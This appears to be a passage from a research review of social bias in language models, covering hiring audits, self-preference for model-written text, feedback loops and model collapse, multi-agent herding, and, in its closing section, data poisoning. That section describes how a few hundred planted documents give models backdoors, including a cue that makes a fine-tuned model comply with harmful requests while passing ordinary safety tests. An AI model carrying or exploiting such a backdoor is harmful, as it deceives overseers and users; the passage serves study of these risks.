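Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) varied dialect instead of names. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, several widely used models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English who expressed the same content. The models were more likely to give the speakers of African American English low-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Yet the same models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly.

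The stereotypes behind these decisions were also more negative than any that people now willingly express. That is weak evidence of amplification, because people may hold stronger prejudices than they admit. Dialect is also a less precise cue than a name, since it can suggest class or education as well as race.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models that passed the usual bias tests rejected stereotypes when asked about them, but still produced stereotyped associations and made stereotyped choices between two candidates. A later study of medical topics, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used a word-association test in which zero means no stereotyped link. The 12,000 scores averaged 0.38, and race had the highest category average, at 0.61. However, word associations don't establish that a model would treat patients differently.

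Newer models can also give neutral reasons for biased decisions, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for White and male candidates with the same résumés. The decision changed with the candidate's group for 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who checked only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

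This bias ran in the opposite direction from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. But Karvonen and Marks signalled race through names and colleges, so their results don't show whether newer models still penalise African American English.

### Which groups the models favour

In some résumé tests, models favour men or White applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which employers can use to find résumés that resemble a job description. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured names associated with women in only 11.1% of cases. They also cite a 2024 study by An, Acquaye and colleagues, in which language models writing emails about hiring decisions favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones.

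Other tests find that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier studies and suggests that this preference is widespread among current models. It describes JobFair, a test by Wang and colleagues that used real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of the ten models tested were biased against men in at least one industry.

The direction of bias can differ within a race or gender. In an experiment with about 361,000 résumés, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

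Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction changed as developers released new models. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | no clear gap |
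| GPT-5.4 mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 12 later models with gender results, ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. None significantly favoured White names or men.

### Why the studies disagree

Release date can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, a version of GPT-3.5, and it favoured men when they asked for a "yes" or "no". But in JobFair, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries.

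The task probably matters more. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5, to estimate salaries from résumés. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but varying the signs of gender and ethnicity. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews in the test by Gao and colleagues.

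These results are compatible because a salary estimate can be a forecast. A model that has learned employers pay men more may predict higher pay for a man and still prefer to interview a woman.

Results also depend on which gender cues a test changes. Keita and colleagues first changed several at once, so a man's résumé might call him "decisive" while a woman's called her "empathetic". To separate the effects, they gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of four models then gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. Much of the original gap was therefore a response to wording that real applicants of either gender might use.

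A model that shows little bias in a simple hiring test can show more when the prompt includes details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks began with prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

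Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) Across all the tests, the differences reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Because the results depend on the prompt, an employer has to test the exact one it plans to use.

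Some reported differences may come from the test's format. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) in which ties and preferences for the first or last option had effects about as large as those of demographic cues. It also describes mixed results from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found that changing names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

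A test that compares only men with women can also miss an effect on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. Compared with that version, either a male or a female name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified candidate and raised a Claude model's score for a well-qualified one.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions against discrimination were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a résumé, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They compared the average activations for text about Black and White people, and for text about women and men. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations change with race or gender. They then edited each list of activations v by the formula

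v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

where v·u measures how far the activations point in that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2, and the edit sets the value to 2 for every candidate. The edit applies to every token and every layer, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

In four openly downloadable models, the edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. General ability fell only slightly, with scores on a broad knowledge test dropping by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The models had favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that preference even though Karvonen and Marks had derived it from different text. This is good evidence that the models were responding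 to race and not just to a college's prestige.

The edit requires access to a model's internal calculations, so an employer that rents a closed commercial model would need the developer to make the change. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening uses.

### What a reversed bias says about the mirror

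A model that mirrored past hiring would favour White names, as employers did in field experiments. Caliskan and colleagues found a similar bias in ordinary web text, where European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were. A preference for Black candidates reverses both patterns, so it distorts them rather than reflecting or amplifying them.

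Gao and colleagues propose that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and that developers later corrected the excess. Results from OLMo 3 give this explanation some support, because each stage of its post-training made women more common in its stories. But Gao and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

The prompts could also have caused part of the reversal. Karvonen and Marks suspected the praise of diversity in Meta's description of its culture, but the bias was about as large after they deleted it. Their prompts still warned against discrimination, which might have influenced the decisions. However, Gao and colleagues' prompt contained no such warning, and most of the later models still favoured Black names, though by no more than about 3 points.

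A reversed bias could still come from training data, which include people's ratings of answers and a great deal of writing about discrimination and how to counter it. A model could learn to compensate from either. The results are evidence against the simpler idea that a model's decisions reproduce those recorded in its data.

### A preference for text written by models

Language models also favour people whose work another language model has written up. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between products, scientific papers or films. Each choice involved two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. They showed every pair in both orders and gave the same task to people who didn't know who had written what. The results for descriptions by GPT-4 were:

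| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss easily, although the human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The evidence for films is weaker, because when GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, models chose them 56% of the time and people chose them 57% of the time.

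Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the same preference on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Each model wrote a new summary for the top of every résumé, then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in the five larger models. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so a bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

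GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even where human judges thought the original was better, so better writing doesn't fully explain their preference. However, the human check was small, with three judges for each comparison and 30 pairs per judge.

Xu and colleagues call this "self-preference", but their main comparison can't show whether models prefer their own writing or model-written text in general. When models chose between two model-written summaries, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards its own, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were the measure of quality.

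Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues, in which every model judged text by every other model. Models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than the general pattern predicted, and the margin of error included zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of 5 points. An applicant may therefore gain from using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

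To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, with two versions of each résumé, and the model chose four of the ten. Versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If "60% more likely" is a ratio, the model-written versions took about 2.5 of the four places. Elsewhere in the paper, the phrase means a difference between two probabilities, which would imply a larger advantage. In a real pool, the benefit would depend on how many applicants used a model, and would disappear if all of them did.

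Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3. A majority vote with two very small models cut it to 30% and 23%, respectively. Adding two voters that choose at random would halve any preference, including a justified one, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. An employer would need to know whether the panel also chose better candidates.

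Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider this bias unlikely to come from training data, but it could plausibly arise from that data indirectly. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Text from one language model tends to be predictable to another, so a general preference for familiar wording could produce the bias even if the training data contained no examples of models favouring models.

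### Prejudices about invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used invented groups to keep existing stereotypes out of the test. A model had to fill 40 jobs in a fictional city, choosing among a Tufa, an Aima, a Reku and a Weki for each one. After each choice, it learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know that.

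The jobs fell into four types, such as those that call for both competence and warmth (doctors) or for neither (janitors). To measure how far a model confined each group to certain types, Wu and colleagues calculated

2 − H, where H = −Σ p·log₂ p

and p is the share of the group's hires in each type. The score is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if they are all in one. Random hiring scored 0.25 on average, because 40 hires never spread out perfectly. People scored 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

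The groups usually ended up in different jobs each time the game restarted, so the models had mostly not brought a fixed prejudice from training. Instead, they amplified chance patterns in their context. For example, after a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, they kept hiring Tufas as doctors. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. Without written reasoning it scored 1.79, but its assignments were much more alike from game to game than those of other models. It may have reacted to the names or their order.

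The models lost nothing by repeating a successful choice in this game, because they earned points only for successful hires and every group was equally good. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and separated the groups less. Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a variety bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group in that type of job. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini separated the groups less than random hiring would.

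Real employers usually know more about a candidate than their group. In a similar game about resettling refugees, when models were also given each person's age and education, most made assignments that were close to random with respect to ethnic group, but Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6. The risk is therefore greatest when a system learns from its own decisions and has little other information about the people it judges.

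### Are newer and larger models more biased?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that many biases are stronger in models than in people and grow with each generation of models. They support the comparison with people by citing Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that language models showed stronger cognitive biases than people when making moral decisions. Such results depend heavily on how researchers present the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, although they did not examine the study by Cheung and colleagues.

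Models may also imitate descriptions of human bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of people's behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about their preferences, but the models still followed the crowd. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling because models learn from them.

The largest test of how model size affects bias is *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026). It covers politicians, countries and companies, not job applicants. The researchers wrote sentences that determined the right answer, such as one in which a country's funding claims do not hold up under scrutiny. They asked 16 open models whether the country was credible, changing only the country's name each time. A country's score is how much better or worse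 it was rated than the average country in the same sentence.

Scores favoured left-wing over right-wing politicians, women over men, and rich Western countries over poorer ones. Ignoring direction, the average bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones. Newer Qwen models were slightly more biased than older ones of the same size, at 0.217 against 0.182. Both differences are small compared with the variation among scores, and with 1.9 billion data points, even trivial differences are statistically significant.

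Post-training appeared to reduce the bias, from 0.432 in base models to 0.346. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the same two numbers for a different measure, the variation between languages. But earlier work also found less bias in post-trained models. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

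Other tests show larger increases. The preference for the model's own résumé summaries rose from 12% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 79% in one with 70 billion. Claude 4 Sonnet scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku in the hiring game. Bias in the medical word-association test was 0.45 in ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 in a tiny Qwen3 model.

Part of this growth may come from the models' greater ability. A weak model that answers almost at random will look fair on any of these tests, while a stronger one detects the style of a text or the result of an earlier hire and responds to it consistently.

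Résumé tests don't show the same growth. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear race gap. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and had no clear gap in 2026. The prompts signalled race only through names and didn't ask about stereotypes, so they tested the kind of hidden bias that is supposed to be growing. The results therefore count against a reply that Marin-Llobet and colleagues might make, that developers have suppressed only the biases that models express openly.

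## Experiments that feed model output back into models

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which contains more and more AI-generated text and images. If one model exaggerates a pattern, a later model trained on its output learns the exaggerated version and may exaggerate it further. Researchers study this feedback loop by retraining models on their own output, often for many rounds. Other experiments leave the models unchanged and let them respond to one another's choices. Feedback loops can also involve people's decisions and police records, and studying those loops requires other kinds of evidence.

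### How a small exaggeration compounds

Suppose again that women make up 66% of the cooks in a set of human-made pictures, and that every model squares its probabilities and rescales them, as a temperature of 0.5 does. If women's share of the training data is x, their share of the model's output is

S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

The first model raises women's share from 66% to 79%. A second model, trained only on the first one's pictures, raises it to 93%, and a third raises it to 99.5%. Each round squares the odds, which start at about 2 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, 14 to 1, and then 202 to 1.

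Fresh human data pull the share back. If a fraction h of each round's training data is new human material and the rest comes from the latest model, women's share of the next model's training data is

h × 0.66 + (1 − h) × S(x)

| Human share of each new dataset | First model's output | Second model's | Third model's | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 93% | 99.5% | close to 100% |
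| 20% | 79% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 79% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| 80% | 79% | 83% | 84% | 84% |

Adding fresh human data in every round stops the drift, but even when it makes up half of the training data, women's share of the output levels off only at 94%. Keeping the original pictures without adding new human ones slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If each round adds a batch of model output as large as the original set and discards nothing, women's share reaches 96% in the fifth round and keeps rising. If the models instead sampled from accurate, unsharpened probabilities, the share would stay near 66% without any fresh human data, apart from chance variation.

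### When a loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a condition under which such a loop stays stable. In their set-up, each round adds m examples with labels from people and k with labels from the current model, and a new model then learns from all the data so far. They call a training method "consistently calibrated" if the bias in a model's output differs from the bias in its training data by no more than δ on average, whatever labels those data contain. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, the bias never moves further from its original level than

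(m + k)/m × δ

The reason is easiest to see once the loop has settled. Let h be the human share of the new data, m/(m + k), and let E be the final excess bias in the model's output. Only the model's labels carry this excess, so the training data contain an excess of (1 − h)E. The model adds at most δ to that, so E ≤ (1 − h)E + δ, which simplifies to E ≤ δ/h. In the half-human row of the table, h = 1/2 and the final model adds 14 points to the bias in its data, so the total excess is 28 points.

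A model that samples labels in proportion to accurate estimates has a small δ. A model that always chooses the most likely label has no such guarantee, because it can exaggerate majorities, and the next model then learns from those labels.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. The first was labelling pictures from a dataset in which half showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The network behaved much like a sampler even though it chose the most likely label, because networks that fit their training examples exactly tend to reproduce the mix of labels in the data when they are uncertain.

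The second task used the same pictures of activities that Zhao and colleagues had used to measure amplification. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people, or about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of these people as women, and 16 rounds of feedback raised the figure to 97%, or to 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from the first model, which left little room for feedback to add more. In mostly male activities, the share of people labelled as men rose in the same way.

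In the third task, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new text in each round. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole text. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The rate in the human text was 23%, so the model reduced toxicity from the start, and beam search reduced it further.

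With beam search, training the model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the longer training made the model far worse at predicting new text, so few developers would want to use it.

These loops are more realistic than many later ones because human data keep arriving. But the pictures and prompts always come from the same source, so the experiments don't capture how a popular model could change what people photograph or write about.

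### Model collapse

Rare cases can disappear when a model learns only from a limited sample of an earlier model's output, even if that output accurately reflects the earlier model's training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of never mentioning it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model that learns only from such a sample can't produce mentions of the disease for the next model to learn from, and only human data can reintroduce them. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse".

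Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shumailov's team repeatedly retrained OPT-125M, a small language model, on text from its earlier versions. Most of the output became more predictable, but the model also produced a longer tail of very unlikely text.

Critics replied that AI text is added to human text on the web instead of replacing it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite two 2024 studies, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues, which showed that mixing real data with synthetic data can prevent collapse. Researchers in the 2026 studies accept this point and examine what happens to particular skills, groups and traits. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model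 Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that training on synthetic data can strengthen a model's strong skills while weakening its weak ones, so a stable average score could hide the damage.

### Political slant in GPT-2

Preventing collapse doesn't always stop a bias from growing. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then produced a new version of each article by continuing it in short blocks, without random sampling, and they trained the next model on the results. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured each article's slant with a separate classifier.

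Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and only about 5% leaned left. Training on the balanced, human-written news articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and retraining on synthetic articles raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round. Since the news articles were balanced, the slant must have come from GPT-2's earlier training.

The quality of the text fell over the same rounds, and by the tenth the sample articles were largely incoherent. To separate the two problems, Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round. When the original articles were balanced, this controlled both the slant and the drop in quality. When they started with only centrist articles, the output became more and more centrist even with real articles kept in, probably because those were all centrist too.

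The published version of the study, *Bias Amplification* (2025), adds simulations in which bias grows without the sampling errors that mainly drive collapse. Bias also grows without sampling errors in the squaring example, which involves no chance. Wang and colleagues also found that the neurons (the model's processing units) that changed along with slant were largely different from those that changed along with text quality. This is weaker evidence of separate causes, because a neuron can change along with a slant without producing it.

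No developer would train ten models in a row on rewrites of the same 1,518 articles, so the experiment can't show how quickly a current model's political leaning would shift. The classifier was also trained on human-written news, so its labels for the incoherent later articles are less reliable.

### Gender gaps in a newer model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for the same separation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent but still small model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on five successive sets of synthetic biographies. In one version of the experiment, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote each biography in full after seeing three real examples. The model either continued learning from round to round or started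 afresh each time on the newest set.

In the test for bias, the model read real biographies and chose between each person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The main score rises when the model recognises a profession more reliably for one gender than for the other.

| Training in each round | Synthetic text | Gap after human data | Round 1 | Highest | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
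| Continued | Completions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued | Whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Started afresh | Completions | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Started afresh | Whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In all four cases the gap widened in the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only general ability would have missed the change. The changes also followed stereotypes, as the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

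The later rounds are harder to interpret because a model can look fairer while its performance deteriorates. When the model continued training on whole biographies, the gap fell almost to its starting point, but the knowledge score dropped from 42% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved while the gap grew. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and synthetic text becomes easier to predict as it becomes more uniform. Wang and colleagues also saw perplexity improve while GPT-2's articles turned into repetitive nonsense. Improved perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model has not degraded. The experiment by Proskurina and colleagues also does not show whether mixing in complete human biographies would have kept the gap from widening.

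### Traits that mostly fade

Roe and colleagues tested a wider range of traits and found that they rarely grew. They gave each initial model one of seven conspicuous traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or cynicism about people, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score out of 100 was at least 15 points above its starting level. When the models learned from documents, the trait was amplified in only 12 of 270 trials and held steady or faded in the rest.

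In similar experiments with chat answers, the amplification was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but nearly disappeared when there were 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds all failed to reproduce the growth. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and the optimistic one eventually wrote mostly lucky emojis.

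Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the main version, they treated the newest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew reliably and the answers stayed fairly coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished.

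The formula for preference training helps explain the difference. Before rescaling, one round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the rewards stay the same and each round's penalty applies to the distance from the previous model, n rounds multiply the probability by exp(nr/β). Restarting from the original model each round applies the factor only once. A company that keeps updating the same chatbot from users' ratings comes closest to training without restarts, although real users won't always prefer the newest model's answer.

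These results are compatible with those of Proskurina and colleagues, because a threshold of 15 points would miss small changes. A trait's origin may also affect whether it grows. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares repeated training to how people pass culture from one generation to the next. Roe and colleagues describe its main result as a proof that biases in a model's prior (its starting assumptions) grow under repeated training. The original model lacked the seven traits, so restarting from it would tend to weaken them, but GPT-2 already had its political slant before the loop began. If this untested explanation is right, biases from pre-training are more likely to grow in a loop than recently acquired ones.

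Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2, but their datasets were small and they tested each trait with only 12 questions. They studied personalities and beliefs, not how models treat social groups.

### Generated pictures in training data

Results for pictures are mixed, even when generated pictures replace all the real ones. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion to generate a new picture for each caption. They then replaced the real pictures with the generated ones, 20% at a time, and trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each mixture.

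As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap in OpenCLIP's accuracy between age groups widened. The gap between men and women narrowed on one of the two test sets, and a gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Around half of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models to write captions. They measured how much more the models' captions revealed about a person's skin tone, without naming it, than human captions did. Once generated pictures had replaced all the real ones, this score had risen from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model and ended at 2.2, where it had started, for the other. Caption quality fell sharply only when the last fifth of the real pictures was replaced, which fits the finding that some real data can prevent collapse.

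The researchers suggest two reasons why bias didn't grow consistently. The real pictures were already very unbalanced, with 3,166 lighter-skinned people and 318 darker-skinned people in one labelled sample, so the generated pictures may have added little bias. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which could have kept OpenCLIP from learning about gender or age. Better generators may blur faces less, which would remove this accidental protection.

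The experiment covers a single pass from one model to another. Chen and colleagues did not retrain Stable Diffusion on the new pictures, and they kept the original captions from the real datasets. The experiment reasonably imitates one contaminated dataset, but a loop in which new generators learn from old ones could behave differently.

### Herding among agents

A pattern can also compound without retraining if models' contexts include one another's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168,480 agents, each a copy of one of 13 language models with an invented personality. Each agent received the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which of those four to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others were shown how many recommendations each song already had, with the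 songs listed either randomly or by popularity.

Showing the models the counts moved every model's recommendations away from the baseline of independent choices, and different songs became popular in different runs. In all 13 models, when the most popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Early leads grew much as chance successes did in the hiring game with invented groups.

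Hashemi and colleagues compared the models with people in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on song downloads. When songs were listed in random order, the models moved on average about nine times as far from their baseline as people did, and about four times as far when popular songs were listed first. In 15 of 16 groups, people's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal over time, while the models showed no consistent recovery. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when popular songs were listed first.

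This comparison is only approximate, because people listened to songs and downloaded them while the models read lyrics. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four also reduced herding. The design resembles a review site where AI agents can see earlier ratings, but a real site would probably mix different models with human users.

### Passing a bias along a chain of agents

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that divided the task of predicting which of 395 students would fail mathematics. One agent summarised patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional statistical model made its own. If the two predictions agreed, the system used the statistical model's result, and if they disagreed, a third agent acted as judge.

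The researchers secretly instructed one or more agents to favour girls or boys in borderline cases. They measured the effect as

(fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's predicted failure rate)

compared with the same system without the instruction. These are the results, in percentage points, when the instruction favoured girls:

| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
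|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents together amplify bias by more than the sum of their separate effects. In this test, that was clearly true of Gemini 3. The difference for GPT-5.4 was small compared with the margins of error, and in the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

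The system could also suppress bias. When only the predicting agent had the secret instruction, adding the statistical model and the judge reduced the effect by an average of 74%. The protection weakened when all the agents were biased, because more disagreements then went to a biased judge.

Dividing work among agents in this way is realistic for tasks such as screening job applicants. But information passed through the system only once, so no effect could build up over repeated rounds. The bias also came from a hidden instruction, so the test resembles deliberate tampering more than bias learned from data.

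## Poisoned data in experiments and on the open web

No step in training checks whether a document is true or why someone wrote it. A model learns planted associations the same way it learns ordinary ones, so anyone who can add to the training data can try to change the model. Developers take much of that data from public websites, many of which let visitors post text. False pages can also reach a model through live search. Most experiments plant data in training sets, while most reports from the open web concern live search.

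### Why a tiny share can be enough

Whether a language model learns a planted pattern depends less on the pattern's share of all the data than on how consistently it holds where it could apply. Suppose 250 documents in a collection of 100 million contain a made-up word followed by gibberish, and the word appears nowhere else. Those documents are only 0.00025% of the collection, but gibberish follows the word every time. The model can learn this pattern without getting worse at anything else. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for planted behaviour that appears only with a particular cue.

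False claims are harder to plant about a familiar subject than about an obscure one. If 250 documents place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and 99,750 place it in Paris, a model that matches the proportions in its data will answer "Rome" once in 400 times, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will always answer "Paris". Exaggerating the majority can strengthen stereotypes, but here it gives some protection. For an obscure subject, the same exaggeration can favor the false claim. If only 50 accurate documents mention a laboratory, 250 false ones make up 83% of what the model learns about it, and the most likely answer is false.

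### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more data, and 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a cue phrase into each training set.

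They then gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the cue, and measured how much the cue raised the perplexity of its answers. A rise of 50 means the text has visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

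Two further experiments gave similar results with other behaviours. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a cue that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that a cue made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the cue the model still refused, so ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the backdoor.

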